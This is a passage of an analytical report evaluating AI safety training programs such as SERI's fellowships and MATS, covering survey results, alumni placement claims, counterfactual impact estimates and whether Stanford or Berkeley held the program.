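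To keep the responses anonymous, the organisers asked each fellow to make up an identifier and use it in every round. Many fellows forgot theirs or skipped a round, so the organisers could match only 25 of the 50 final responses to a first-round response. Any claim about how fellows changed over the summer therefore rests on about 25 people, perhaps ten of them from SERI. Fellows who enjoyed the program were probably more willing to fill in a third form.

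### What the summer fellows reported

Surveyed fellows estimated how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average estimate was about 80 per cent at the start and did not measurably rise. The fellowships seem to have attracted people who had already decided on such work, which left little room for an increase.

CHERI's fellows began less committed and changed more, and four of them lowered their estimates sharply. CHERI's founder explained that the program had deliberately accepted some applicants who were new to the subject. The organiser of a similar fellowship at the University of Chicago, which used its own questionnaire, reported a dramatic rise in how important its fellows thought the work was, but gave no figures for the rise. About two thirds of those fellows had been new to the subject. It makes sense that newcomers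 changed more, since a program can't persuade people to take up work they already plan to do.

Without a place, fellows would most likely have taken an internship outside the field, studied or done research on their own, done nothing related to a career, or taken another job in effective altruism. The fellowship therefore probably gave many of them a summer of work on existential risk that they would not otherwise have done, even if it did not lead to a career in the field.

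The results on research skill are hard to reconcile. Fellows rated their gain at 5.7 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. But they felt no more comfortable than before about taking on a long research project. Their comfort with starting an organisation or running a large event rose more, though the programs taught neither. Fellows may have improved while also learning how hard research is, or they may have wanted to believe the summer had been useful. Their mentors could have helped settle this, but the survey did not include them.

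Nearly every SERI fellow credited themselves with less than half of the idea for their project, while most Cambridge fellows credited themselves with more than half. SERI's applicants had proposed their own questions in 2020, but by 2022 SERI no longer asked for a proposal, and ideas came largely from mentors or other people, as they did in MATS.

The survey also gives some support to Kidd's case for working in one place. Fully remote fellows finished with about four people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, while the others had about ten. Remote fellows expected to stay in touch with two fellows, and the others with five. However, the organisers did not randomly assign fellows to work remotely. Nearly all the Cambridge fellows worked fully in person and nearly all the Swiss ones partly in person, while SERI's were split among all three arrangements. Most of the fully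 remote fellows were therefore SERI's, and the gap may partly reflect other differences between the programs. Fellows who met for only part of the summer did about as well as those who lived together throughout, and CHERI guaranteed its fellows only a week and a weekend together, which suggests that a short stay brings much of the benefit.

Most fellows ranked AI as the greatest existential risk, and climate change fell in their rankings over the summer. Technical AI alignment and research in general were among the most common career plans in the survey. These results fit the evidence from SERI's reading groups, which suggested that its students were more focused on alignment than its conferences and publications were.

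### The MATS reports of 2023 and 2024

MATS has published much more about its scholars, starting with the cohort that began under the Stanford name and finished after the program dropped it. Rocket, Gil and colleagues, who were MATS staff, reported in December 2023 that 60 scholars had worked with 15 mentors that summer. Only 30 per cent were students, and 13 per cent already had a doctorate. MATS's *Summer 2023* adds that about a third of the projects were on evaluating models and demonstrating their capabilities, and a fifth were on interpretability.

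The scholars rated their gain in technical skill, compared with the summer they would otherwise have had, at 7.2 out of 10. They reported making ten professional connections on average and rated their mentors at 8 out of 10.

The following winter's cohort had 63 scholars. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives the number of mentors as 20 in its summary but 23 in the main text, which lists them by name, so 23 is probably right. Scholars reported improving by 1.9 points out of 10 in breadth of knowledge, 1.5 in technical depth and 1.4 in research taste, meaning judgement about what to work on. People learn something in almost any three months, so these gains mean little without a comparison.

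Mentors also rated 56 of the scholars. They thought 77 per cent could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41 per cent could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI company, and 16 per cent could found a research organisation. Mentors have a better basis for these judgements than the scholars themselves. But they had chosen these scholars and spent a winter mentoring them, and they were judging only what the scholars could do.

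At the start of the winter program, staff asked scholars what they would most likely be doing if MATS did not exist. This was the winter survey's most useful question, because the answers could not be influenced by how much scholars had enjoyed the program. About 24 per cent said they would have done alignment research alone, 13 per cent alignment research with a mentor, 21 per cent other work at a technology company, and 13 per cent classes. So up to 37 per cent would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway. One scholar named the Astra Fellowship as the alternative, and some mentors said they would have mentored in another program, so other programs might have done a little of MATS's work.

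According to the reports, more than 60 per cent of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the winter, and more scholars worried about funding than at the start.

In a comment on the summer report, MATS staff wrote that the best one to five scholars might account for most of a cohort's impact, and that it took three to twelve months to tell. If they are right, an average over 60 people is a poor measure of what the program achieved.

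### Where the alumni went

In October 2024 MATS published its first survey of what alumni were doing. It covered the first four cohorts, from the pilot to summer 2023, which were the four that began under the Stanford name. Of the respondents, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI systems, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 per cent in the field. The independent researchers included people living on short grants, and one alumnus wrote that this way of working had proved too stressful.

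The survey's main weakness is that only 72 people replied, 46 per cent of those who had taken part. About 56 of the 72 were in the field. If none of the other 83 or so alumni were, the true share would be 36 per cent, and if all of them were, it would be 90 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so this survey alone can't rule out a true share of 60 per cent.

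About 68 per cent of alumni respondents had published alignment research during or since the program, and the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. Of the respondents asked about a publication, 78 per cent said that it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure is hard to interpret because "possibly" might mean a one-in-ten chance. Only 8 per cent said that MATS had made the publication's quality much higher.

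Some alumni also had complaints. One thought the program had slightly harmed relations with a doctoral supervisor, and another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in industry. A third came away feeling out of place in the field and less interested in it.

MATS first reported that 7 per cent of responding alumni worked on making AI more capable, which some people in the field think adds to the danger. It later corrected the figure to 1.4 per cent, one person out of 72, because two of the people it had counted belonged to a later cohort and two more had answered after the cut-off date. Respondents chose their own category, and those on the safety teams of large AI companies generally chose safety. A critic who thinks such teams help companies build more powerful systems would classify them differently.

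MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, or roughly 28 per cent if it wrote to all 446 alumni it was counting a few months later. According to an unsigned analysis, apparently written inside MATS, the sample leans heavily towards successful and engaged alumni. The analysis's employment figures are not usable, because they show 94 per cent of respondents from the latest group at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent at frontier laboratories (the companies that build the most advanced models), and so many people could hardly belong to both categories. The answers about what had helped are more plausible. Thirty-two people named better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

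### The 80 per cent figure

MATS now usually cites a single figure, that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety. In a fundraising appeal for 2026, Kidd wrote that the figure applied to alumni from before 2025, and that 10 per cent had founded safety organisations or teams. MATS gave the figure without the date limit in its call for applications to the summer 2026 program and on its home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, as it stood in August 2026.

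| Claim | People covered | Share in the field | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni survey, 2024 | 72 of about 155, first four cohorts | 78% | Alumni's own answers |
| Fundraising appeal for 2026 | Alumni from before 2025 | 80% | Not stated |
| Call for summer 2026 | All alumni | About 80% | Not stated |
| Home page, August 2026 | All alumni | 80% | Not stated |

The date limit matters because many recent alumni are, in effect, still in the program. According to *Applying to MATS*, about three quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, which makes up most of the average fellow's time in the program. People on an extension are working on AI safety, but MATS is paying for it. Counting only people who finished before 2025 would exclude most of them, while a count of all alumni might include them.

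MATS may have found the 80 per cent figure by looking up its alumni. It said in 2024 that it was tracing where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information, and would publish the result separately. That would be a better method than a survey, because people who don't answer questionnaires still tend to have LinkedIn pages. But MATS has not said whether it got the figure this way, or how it classified independent researchers, doctoral students and people it could not find.

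The number of alumni has grown quickly. MATS had trained about 155 people by autumn 2023, and The Cognitive Revolution reported a total of 446 in January 2026. The MATS home page listed more than 527 by August, and the later figure of 631 suggests that MATS has since added its summer cohort. Kidd said the program supported 100 fellows twice a year, with plans for 120. MATS scheduled its first autumn cohort for 28 September to 4 December 2026.

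### From a placement rate to an effect

A placement rate of 80 per cent can include people who would have entered the field without the program. Suppose that 100 people take part and 80 later work in AI safety. If half of those 80 would have done so anyway, the program added 40 people to the field. If half of all 100 participants would have done so anyway, it added 30.

If employers would have filled half of the 40 extra jobs with someone equally good, the field gained 20 people. Kidd puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, so 100 fellows would cost about $4.1 million. With 80 per cent of alumni working in the field, that comes to $51,000 for each of them, $102,000 for each person who would not otherwise have entered the field, and $204,000 for each person gained after allowing for the jobs that others would have filled.

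The half in this example is an assumption, and there is little evidence for any particular share. The 37 per cent who would have done alignment research in the winter of 2023–24 is a possible starting point. But a scholar who would have spent that winter at a software company might still have moved into safety a year later, so the long-run share could be higher. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without the programme. She suggests that MATS may be measuring how well it chooses people and reporting this as the effect of its training. Kidd himself thinks choosing matters more to the results than training does.

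Kidd replied to her that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, and does not claim that they all needed the program to get there. This is a fair point. If the 40 people who would have entered anyway each started a year sooner, the field gained 40 years of research that the simple calculation leaves out. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years would value those years highly. But the claim that MATS speeds up entry needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of how quickly alumni found a first job with how quickly similar people outside the program did.

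Some of the credit for alumni's work belongs to others. A paper by a scholar and a mentor counts as an output of MATS, but the mentor might have written something similar alone. In the winter of 2023–24, 95 per cent of mentors said that taking on another scholar would have reduced progress on their own projects. Training scholars therefore took some of experienced researchers' time away from their own work, and neither the placement rate nor the cost per fellow includes this.

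Programs also share participants. The home page names Naci Cankaya, now at MIRI, who did research under both SPAR and MATS. It also features a study of AI-driven theft from blockchain contracts that came from a joint project with Anthropic's fellowship. If each program counts such people and papers in full, the programs' combined totals overstate the field's output.

The strongest claims about MATS's effect come from people who founded organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research in London, says on the MATS home page that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the founders needed to know and trust each other first. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organisation, is more cautious. Kidd quotes him as saying that Timaeus's research agenda would probably have existed without MATS, but more than a year later. If a few alumni account for most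 of MATS's impact, these two judgements may be better evidence of it than the percentages, though both men are describing their own success and MATS chose to publish them.

### Applicants who just missed a place

Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs that train people for AI safety and found that none had published a comparison group. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. BlueDot Impact reported that a quarter of its graduates got "impactful roles" within six months but did not define the term. She counted MATS among the most transparent programs.

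She proposed using regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who scored just above the cutoff for an offer with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be much alike, so if the first more often ends up working in safety, the program probably caused most of the difference. Application scores are noisy enough to make that assumption reasonable. In one exercise she cites, a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.4 points out of 10, and the researcher had first rated one of the two best performers as below average.

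MATS could apply the method to its own records. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts* reports that 2,210 people completed applications for summer 2026, about 600 went through to the mentors and about 120 received offers. A comparison at the 600 mark would be nearly useless, because few of the people just above it got in. If one in ten did, and the program raised their chance of a safety career by 30 percentage points, the people just above and just below the mark would differ by only 3 points. It would be better to compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first on that mentor's waiting list. If each group had 120 people, and 80 per cent of one and 50 per cent of the other worked in the field, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points. A difference of 30 points would be clear, but one of 5 points could not be distinguished from chance.

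Future Academy, a program meant to draw people into effective altruism, made a similar comparison with the 30 best applicants it had rejected. Only 14 replied, and ten of them had done nothing similar instead. The rejected applicants had a final score 40 per cent lower than the fellows on the program's own outcome measure. Future Academy presented this as possible support for its model and noted that it was not a randomised trial. It had also ranked the fellows higher when it selected them, and more than half of the comparison group did not reply. Looking up careers in public records would avoid the problem of missing replies.

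One commenter on the audit wanted MATS to go further and admit some of its best applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that every cohort matters when powerful AI may be only years away, that mentors volunteer their time and will not take people they did not choose, and that results take six to eighteen months. These are real obstacles to a lottery, but Thomas-Walters pointed out that they don't apply to her design, which uses decisions MATS has already made.

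Someone who had worked on ML4Good, which runs short courses in AI safety, raised a better objection. They argued that such programs exist mainly for their three or so best participants, whom a comparison of applicants near the cutoff would never include. Thomas-Walters answered that the very best would probably have succeeded without help, so the program may do most for people near the cutoff. Apollo is a counterexample if Hobbhahn is right, but nobody has the data to settle the question in general.

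Kidd said that MATS was preparing an updated analysis, and that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had not published the results. He agreed that an evaluation by a capable independent team would be better than either.

### Does fast growth dilute the field?

Some people worry that rapid growth will attract newcomers who are less able or less committed than earlier researchers, drawn by money or status, and that there will be too few experienced researchers to guide them. MATS is large enough for this to matter. In its winter 2023–24 report, it estimated that there were about 500 technical safety researchers in the world, so a cohort of 60 equalled 12 per cent of the field. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research programs of this kind in 2026. Żurek's review suggests that the field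 lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If so, training more junior researchers does little to relieve the shortage.

MATS's main reply, *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* (2023), said that the program had advertised the summer cohort more widely, including on the channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. MATS expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result, but had not seen a flood of applications from those sources. In a comment on the post, MATS agreed that if powerful AI is a long way off, growing the field quickly is a risk and slower, more careful research seems wise, but its leaders expected powerful AI to arrive fairly soon. MATS also wanted more senior people, since only about one scholar in ten was a postdoctoral researcher.

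In a comment on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, staff later reported that mentors had rated scholars out of 10 on whether they wanted above all to reduce the risks from AI. The median score was 8, and 85 per cent of scholars scored at least 6. The other 15 per cent scored 5 or below, where 5 described someone who might switch to other work if safety became too inconvenient. Mentors were again rating people they had picked, which may have raised the scores. The staff also acknowledged that well-meaning young researchers might change their values after joining a large AI company, and planned a workshop on the subject.

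The applicant figures are better evidence against dilution. MATS accepted 15 per cent of 429 applicants for winter 2023–24 and made offers to about 5 per cent of 2,210 for summer 2026, so it became more selective as it grew. The number of mentors also grew faster than the number of scholars. The summer 2023 cohort had four scholars per mentor, while cohorts now have around 120 fellows and 100 mentors, though some mentors may share a fellow.

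MATS can answer the worry about quality by pointing to how many applicants it turns away. But greater selectivity also makes MATS more likely to pick people who would have succeeded anyway, which weakens the case that alumni owe their careers to the program.

### Comparing the programs, and the Stanford name

Fellows from SERI and the other two initiatives put their chance of a five-year career in existential risk at about 80 per cent, and MATS says that 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety. The first figure is what mostly young people expected of their own careers, across all existential risks, while the second counts jobs in one field among older people with more technical training. SERI does not seem to have published a count of where its fellows ended up, so the two programs' placement rates cannot be compared.

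Even the skill ratings can't be compared directly, because SERI's fellows rated their summer against an academic internship and MATS's scholars rated theirs against whatever they would have done instead. Both groups valued the people they met. Networking was near the top of the fellows' list, and in the 2024 alumni survey 82 per cent of MATS respondents called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, while 72 per cent said the same of mentorship.

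None of the surveys asked about Stanford. SERI's 2022 fellowship recruited through effective altruism conferences and online forums, and 21 of its 33 fellows worked remotely, so its results show little about how a campus program affects Stanford students. The current version accepts only Stanford students. It might change its fellows' minds more if it reaches people who are new to the subject, as Chicago's did.

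Having Stanford's name on their CVs could have helped MATS scholars find work. In the 2024 survey, 38 per cent of alumni said that MATS had given them credentials that employers could recognise. All of these alumni came from cohorts that began under Stanford's name, and an employer in 2022 had probably heard of Stanford but not of MATS. However, scholars also left with a reference from a known mentor, which would have meant more to the few organisations hiring for alignment. MATS could test this by publishing placement rates for each cohort, but the rates could also differ because the earliest scholars have had the longest to find work and the number of safety jobs has changed since they started looking.

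## Stanford and Berkeley compared: does the move show a weaker hold?

MATS started under Stanford's name and now runs from Berkeley as an independent charity. At least four explanations could account for the move. Stanford may have had the program and failed to keep it, or it may have lent only its name and some student organisers. Campus projects funded by outside grants may commonly leave as they grow, whatever the university. Or Berkeley's off-campus offices and nonprofits may have attracted the program regardless of what Stanford did.

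Each explanation leads to different expectations about the four parts of institutional hold.

| Explanation | People | Money | Space | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford had the program and could not keep it | Organisers on Stanford's payroll, who later left it | Grants to Stanford, later redirected | Rooms on campus, later given up | Someone at Stanford with authority over MATS, who tried to keep it |
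| Stanford lent a name and student organisers | Students, volunteers or people another body employed | No grants to Stanford at any stage | No rooms on campus | Nobody at Stanford choosing leaders or mentors |
| Campus projects leave as they grow | Staff leave the payroll as numbers rise | Early grants to the university, larger ones elsewhere | Campus rooms until they are too small | The university agrees to let go |
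| Berkeley drew the program in | Mentors already in Berkeley | Either route | Berkeley offices before the break with Stanford | Organisers who follow the mentors |

The grants count most heavily against the idea that Stanford had the program and lost it, because Open Philanthropy paid for every cohort through outside nonprofits and Stanford had no MATS grant to lose. They also count against the idea that MATS outgrew the campus, since even the grant for the tiny pilot went to BERI. Growth better explains why MATS later left BERI.

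The order of events fits the idea that Berkeley attracted MATS. Scholars were living and working there by July 2022, about a year before the organisers stopped using Stanford's name. Kidd told Into AI Safety that he had built strong connections with grantmakers and heads of organisations by moving to Berkeley and going to "all the retreats", so the city offered access to money as well as mentors. But the order would be the same if Stanford had lent only its name, because the organisers would then have had to find rooms elsewhere.

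These two explanations are compatible. If Stanford supplied little more than a name, the program could leave easily, and the mentors and offices in Berkeley would explain where it went. The idea that Stanford had the program and lost it remains possible mainly because it is still unclear who employed Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop in 2021 and 2022 and whether anyone at the university could overrule them.

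### The city of Berkeley and the university

MATS moved to the city of Berkeley, not to the University of California, Berkeley. The university received none of the published MATS grants, and MATS does not list it as an employer of any of its 2022 mentors.

Constellation, the best-known office in the area, is also separate from the university. It describes itself as an independent research centre and belongs to its own nonprofit. Cause IQ lists its address as 2150 Shattuck Avenue, a few minutes' walk from campus. Saying that MATS "went to Berkeley" could easily mislead a listener into thinking that one university took a program from another.

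The move therefore doesn't show which university has the weaker hold. If the absence of MATS from Stanford is a sign of a weak hold, so is its absence from UC Berkeley, which was close to the program.

The university and the offices around it do exchange people. Stuart Russell directs UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works on technical AI safety. His *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists four students who had just finished their doctorates, including Adam Gleave, who went to FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that runs one of the Berkeley offices Kidd recommends. People also went the other way. CHAI counted a paper by Johannes Treutlein, a MATS scholar in summer 2022, among its graduate students' work for the following year, so he had probably joined the centre. A program in the same city benefits from these moves without either side controlling the other.

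### Alignment research at the two universities, 2021 to 2023

CHAI is part of UC Berkeley's main AI laboratory and is funded by gifts from independent donors. Between May 2022 and April 2023, its students published 32 papers, and it added three postdoctoral researchers, four affiliated faculty and two graduate students. Its research on "assistance games" concerns how an AI system can best learn what a person wants from instructions that may be mistaken. CHAI researchers and their collaborators also beat a superhuman Go program with a strategy so silly that, according to Russell, no human would fall for it. He took this as a sign that such systems don't understand the game as people do.

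Stanford had less alignment research than Berkeley, and most of it depended on a few professors. The main one was Percy Liang, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Research on Foundation Models. Foundation models are large systems, such as language models, that developers adapt to many uses. In May 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students to work on AI safety and alignment, according to its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*. Good Ventures lists a second grant for his research, of $1.5 million over three years, which probably began when the first ended in 2021. A much smaller grant of $153,820, described in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI Alignment Research (Barrett and Viteri)*, went to Clark Barrett, a professor of computer science, and the student Scott Viteri.

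SERI had one full-time employee in 2022 and did no technical research of this kind. According to Founders Pledge, in 2021 it still hoped to support new courses on "unaligned artificial intelligence" and make small grants to Stanford researchers working on existential threats. The student group that set out to make Stanford a centre for AI safety started only in the summer of 2022, when MATS was already on its second cohort.

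The grants allow one reasonably fair comparison, because the funder and the stated purpose were the same and each university received the money itself. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records $5,555,550 for CHAI's first years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a January 2021 renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, compared with $500,000 a year for Liang's second grant. Over the whole period, CHAI received $17.5 million and the three Stanford grants totaled $3 million, a ratio of nearly six to one.

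The ratio is rough because Open Philanthropy may have made other alignment grants to Stanford, Liang's laboratory had other funding, and the amounts reflect one funder's opinion. Still, a few missing grants probably don't explain a gap this large.

The same grants also show that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay both universities directly for alignment work while it was paying BERI for MATS. So a general reluctance to fund universities does not explain why the MATS money bypassed Stanford. The organisers or the funder must have had a reason particular to MATS, most likely that nobody at Stanford was going to run it.

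### The same places in 2026

Stanford now has a larger group of people working on AI safety, though most of them mean something different by the term. The Stanford Center for AI Safety is part of the School of Engineering and is separate from the San Francisco charity of almost the same name that Zhang helped to found. Its *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective company members, lists three co-directors, at least 16 affiliated faculty, eight postdoctoral and visiting scholars and more than 30 graduate students. Stanford's list of the centre's people now has 19 affiliated faculty, ten postdoctoral and visiting researchers and 39 graduate students. Both SERI directors are among the faculty.

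Much of the centre's research is on verification, which means trying to prove mathematically that a system has a stated property, such as that its output will stay within a certain limit for every input in a certain range. This is useful for aircraft and cars, where engineers can usually write down what must not happen. Alignment researchers start from the problem that people often can't write down what they want. Of the 39 graduate students, two give alignment as their subject in their one-line descriptions, while four work on navigation on or around the Moon. These descriptions probably understate the overlap with MATS, since a few other students study safeguards for language models or failures in the models' reasoning. Even so, most of the centre's students work on subjects far from those of MATS.

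The centre's teaching has moved somewhat closer. Its brochure lists 13 courses, two with AI safety in the title. Max Lamparth, the SERI postdoctoral fellow, teaches one of them, "Introduction to AI Safety". It is probably the class that Edwards told The Washington Post to expect in 2023.

The centre does not give a total budget. Companies pay $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 a year to join, and the centre lists two "core" members and one associate. If core members pay the top rate and associates the middle one, the three bring in $750,000 a year. The centre also has other sponsors, including federal ones and Open Philanthropy. Members may ask that any extra money they give support a particular subject or professor, but the program director decides how to allocate it, so Stanford keeps control of the spending.

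The Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) is much larger. In 2024–25, according to Stanford HAI, it took in $36.2 million, spent $34.5 million and distributed $12.8 million to researchers in all seven of Stanford's schools. It lists the Center for AI Safety and Liang's foundation-models centre among its ten centres and collaborations. The foundation-models centre was already part of the institute in 2021–22, according to Stanford HAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2023). Most of HAI's subjects, such as education, medicine and the economy, have little to do with alignment, and it does not report safety spending separately. Its clearest safety output comes from the foundation-models centre, which tested 78 language models on five safety datasets in 2024–25 and publishes the results as a leaderboard.

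Adding up the staff of Stanford's centers would count some people twice, because Mykel Kochenderfer co-directs the Center for AI Safety and is a senior fellow at HAI, and the postdoc Duncan Eddy belongs to both. The student group, Stanford AI Alignment, still aims to help students start AI safety careers sooner and to build a community at Stanford. It does not seem to publish a budget or staff count.

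In Berkeley, the biggest change has been outside the university. Constellation took in $6.0 million in 2023 and $12.6 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*, which compiles figures from tax returns. Its 2024 income exceeded Open Philanthropy's five-year grant to CHAI. Constellation lists 33 staff, and one of its teams supports fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Constellation's own. Its *Astra Fellowship* offers $8,400 a month, more than SERI's summer fellows get for ten weeks, and access to more than 300 weekly visitors.

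Constellation's staff include Morgan Simpson, a former SERI summer fellow, and Aris Richardson and Henry Sleight, who both worked for MATS. But Constellation, at least in its present form, can't have been what first drew MATS to Berkeley, because Cause IQ dates the charity to 2023 and MATS had already held a summer cohort there by then. In 2022 the attractions were the Lightcone offices and research nonprofits such as MIRI and Redwood Research.

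| Measure | Stanford | UC Berkeley | Outside both universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's alignment grants from 2021 | $0.5 million a year (Liang) | $2.4 million a year (CHAI) | $6.9 million for four MATS cohorts |
| Total income | HAI, 2024–25: $36.2 million | No like figure | Constellation, 2024: $12.6 million |
| People | Center for AI Safety, 2026: 19 affiliated faculty, 10 postdoctoral and visiting researchers, 39 graduate students | CHAI, 2022–23: 9 people added in a year | Constellation, 2026: 33 staff |
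| Output | Foundation-models centre, 2024–25: 78 language models tested for safety | CHAI, 2022–23: 32 student papers | No like figure |

Only the first row gives comparable figures, and only for the two universities. HAI's income covers every use of AI, and the head counts also include affiliates who have other main jobs, such as Luby. There is no comparable figure for FAR.AI's offices.

On the available evidence, UC Berkeley had the stronger alignment group from 2021 to 2023. Stanford has since expanded its work on safety in general, but there is no good measure of whether it has caught up on alignment.

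### Programs that left and programs that stayed

The Cambridge reading course that supplied the pilot's participants also left a campus setting and is now BlueDot Impact, an independent organisation. Offices in Berkeley are very unlikely to have drawn it away, since people take the course from home.

In both cases, students and recent graduates did much of the organising, most of the teachers were not professors at the university, and the organisers dropped the university town's name within a few years. Cambridge therefore gives some support to the view that programs of this kind were never firmly attached to a university. The support is modest because the Cambridge and Stanford organisers knew each other and belonged to the same movement, so they may have made the same choice together. "Cambridge", like "Berkeley", is also the name of a city, so the University of Cambridge may have had no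 part in the course.

Stanford was not unusual in having students whose safety work relied on charitable money the university did not handle. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Student AI Safety Groups* records $1,170,000 in October 2024 for the running costs of two student groups, one at Harvard and one at MIT. The money went to a nonprofit and not to either university, though the groups kept their campus names.

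The closest counter-case is CHAI's internship, which has stayed with the university's centre. Like MATS, it brings newcomers to Berkeley to do safety research with more experienced people, and BERI handles part of its money too. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of a $1,050,000 grant to BERI for two years of stipends, software and computing for the interns, following earlier support in February 2022. CHAI reported that an intern, Tianyi Qiu, had a paper accepted at a workshop of a leading AI conference in 2024.

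So neither payment through BERI nor being near the Berkeley offices is enough to make a program leave its university. The main difference seems to be the mentors. CHAI's interns work on the centre's projects with its own researchers, under a professor, so the internship would lose its supervisors if it left the university. None of the known MATS mentors worked for Stanford, so MATS lost none of its mentors by leaving.

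Stanford has a smaller counterexample of its own. Good Ventures lists a gift of $165,000 to the university for Philip Trammell to organise an intensive summer course on the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. HAI, which lists Trammell as a postdoctoral fellow, reports what is almost certainly the same course, held over two weeks for 40 doctoral students from the world's top economics programs. Stanford received the money, employed the organiser and taught students who were mostly from elsewhere, as one might have expected it to do with MATS. But a two-week course is much easier to host than a program with months of housing and research, and the course is too new to know whether it will stay at Stanford.

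HAI is the best evidence against a general rule that projects funded by outside money leave as they grow. Gifts and similar income made up 83.5 per cent of its income in 2024–25, yet it has been absorbing other parts of Stanford, including the long-established AI laboratory. Its leaders include a former provost and senior professors, and it gives money to faculty in every school, so many people at Stanford have a reason to keep it. Almost nobody at Stanford had such a reason to keep MATS. Nobody seems to have counted how many university projects of this type leave and how many stay, so "commonly" in the third explanation is still a guess.

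### The best case for a weak hold, and the best case against it

Stanford's failure to do more to keep MATS is a better ground for criticism than the move itself. People inside SERI built one of the main alignment training programs under Stanford's name, just before the subject became important. Stanford had the means to keep it. It could have sponsored visas, its AI institute had a budget far larger than MATS needed, it was already receiving alignment grants from the same funder, and it was within driving distance of the mentors. Yet it does not seem to have offered the program a post, an office or a professor, partly because it had few people of its own who could have supervised the scholars. On this view, MATS left because Stanford was weak in alignment, and the gap between Stanford's grants and CHAI's supports that.

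The case is serious, but it depends on Stanford having wanted the program. Universities mostly train their own students, and MATS gave no degrees and took applicants from anywhere. Edwards distrusted the forums where the field did much of its work. If Stanford never tried to keep MATS, that may have been a poor choice, but it is little evidence that Stanford struggles to keep programs it wants. The critic's evidence is also more relevant to Stanford's alignment research than to its control of MATS, and the grants would support the point just as well if MATS had never existed.

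The best defence of Stanford is that UC Berkeley did not take over MATS either, even though it had a well-funded alignment centre, a famous director and the scholars living in its own city. Stanford has also kept most of what its professors started, including SERI, the summer fellowship and the symposium, and has added a regular class on AI safety. Where its own staff led the work, Stanford employed them, received at least some of the money and set the rules, as UC Berkeley did with CHAI. Neither university had this sort of hold on MATS, whose mentors worked for other organisations.

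This reply mistakenly treats missing records from 2021 and 2022 as evidence that Stanford had no control. SERI recruited for MATS under Stanford's name for almost two years. If a Stanford employee ran the pilot as part of the job, the university had some authority over the program and let it lapse, perhaps without noticing, which would show a weak hold.

### Records that would decide

The most useful documents would be Stanford's appointment and payroll records for Zhang, Warlop and anyone else who organised the pilot and the summer 2022 cohort. If Stanford was paying them to run MATS, the view that it contributed only its name would be wrong. If they were volunteers or were paid by BERI, the view that Stanford had the program and lost it would have little support.

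Stanford's research office would know whether anyone ever tried to bring a MATS grant to the university. The strongest evidence that Stanford could not keep the program would be an application that it refused, or that the organisers abandoned because the process was too slow. If nobody applied, the organisers had probably never thought of MATS as Stanford's program.

Any agreement between BERI and SERI would show who could dismiss the directors, choose the mentors or close the program. BERI's tax filings for 2021 and 2022 would show whether it passed money on to Stanford. The leases for the pilot's office and the scholars' housing would show where the program was located before summer 2022 and who was responsible for the space.

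Letters or emails from 2023 between SERI's directors and Kidd and Smith would show who proposed dropping the name and whether anyone at Stanford asked MATS to stay.

Ranking the two universities would require other records: budgets, staff numbers and alignment papers for CHAI and for all of Stanford's alignment work, from the same year and using the same definition of alignment.
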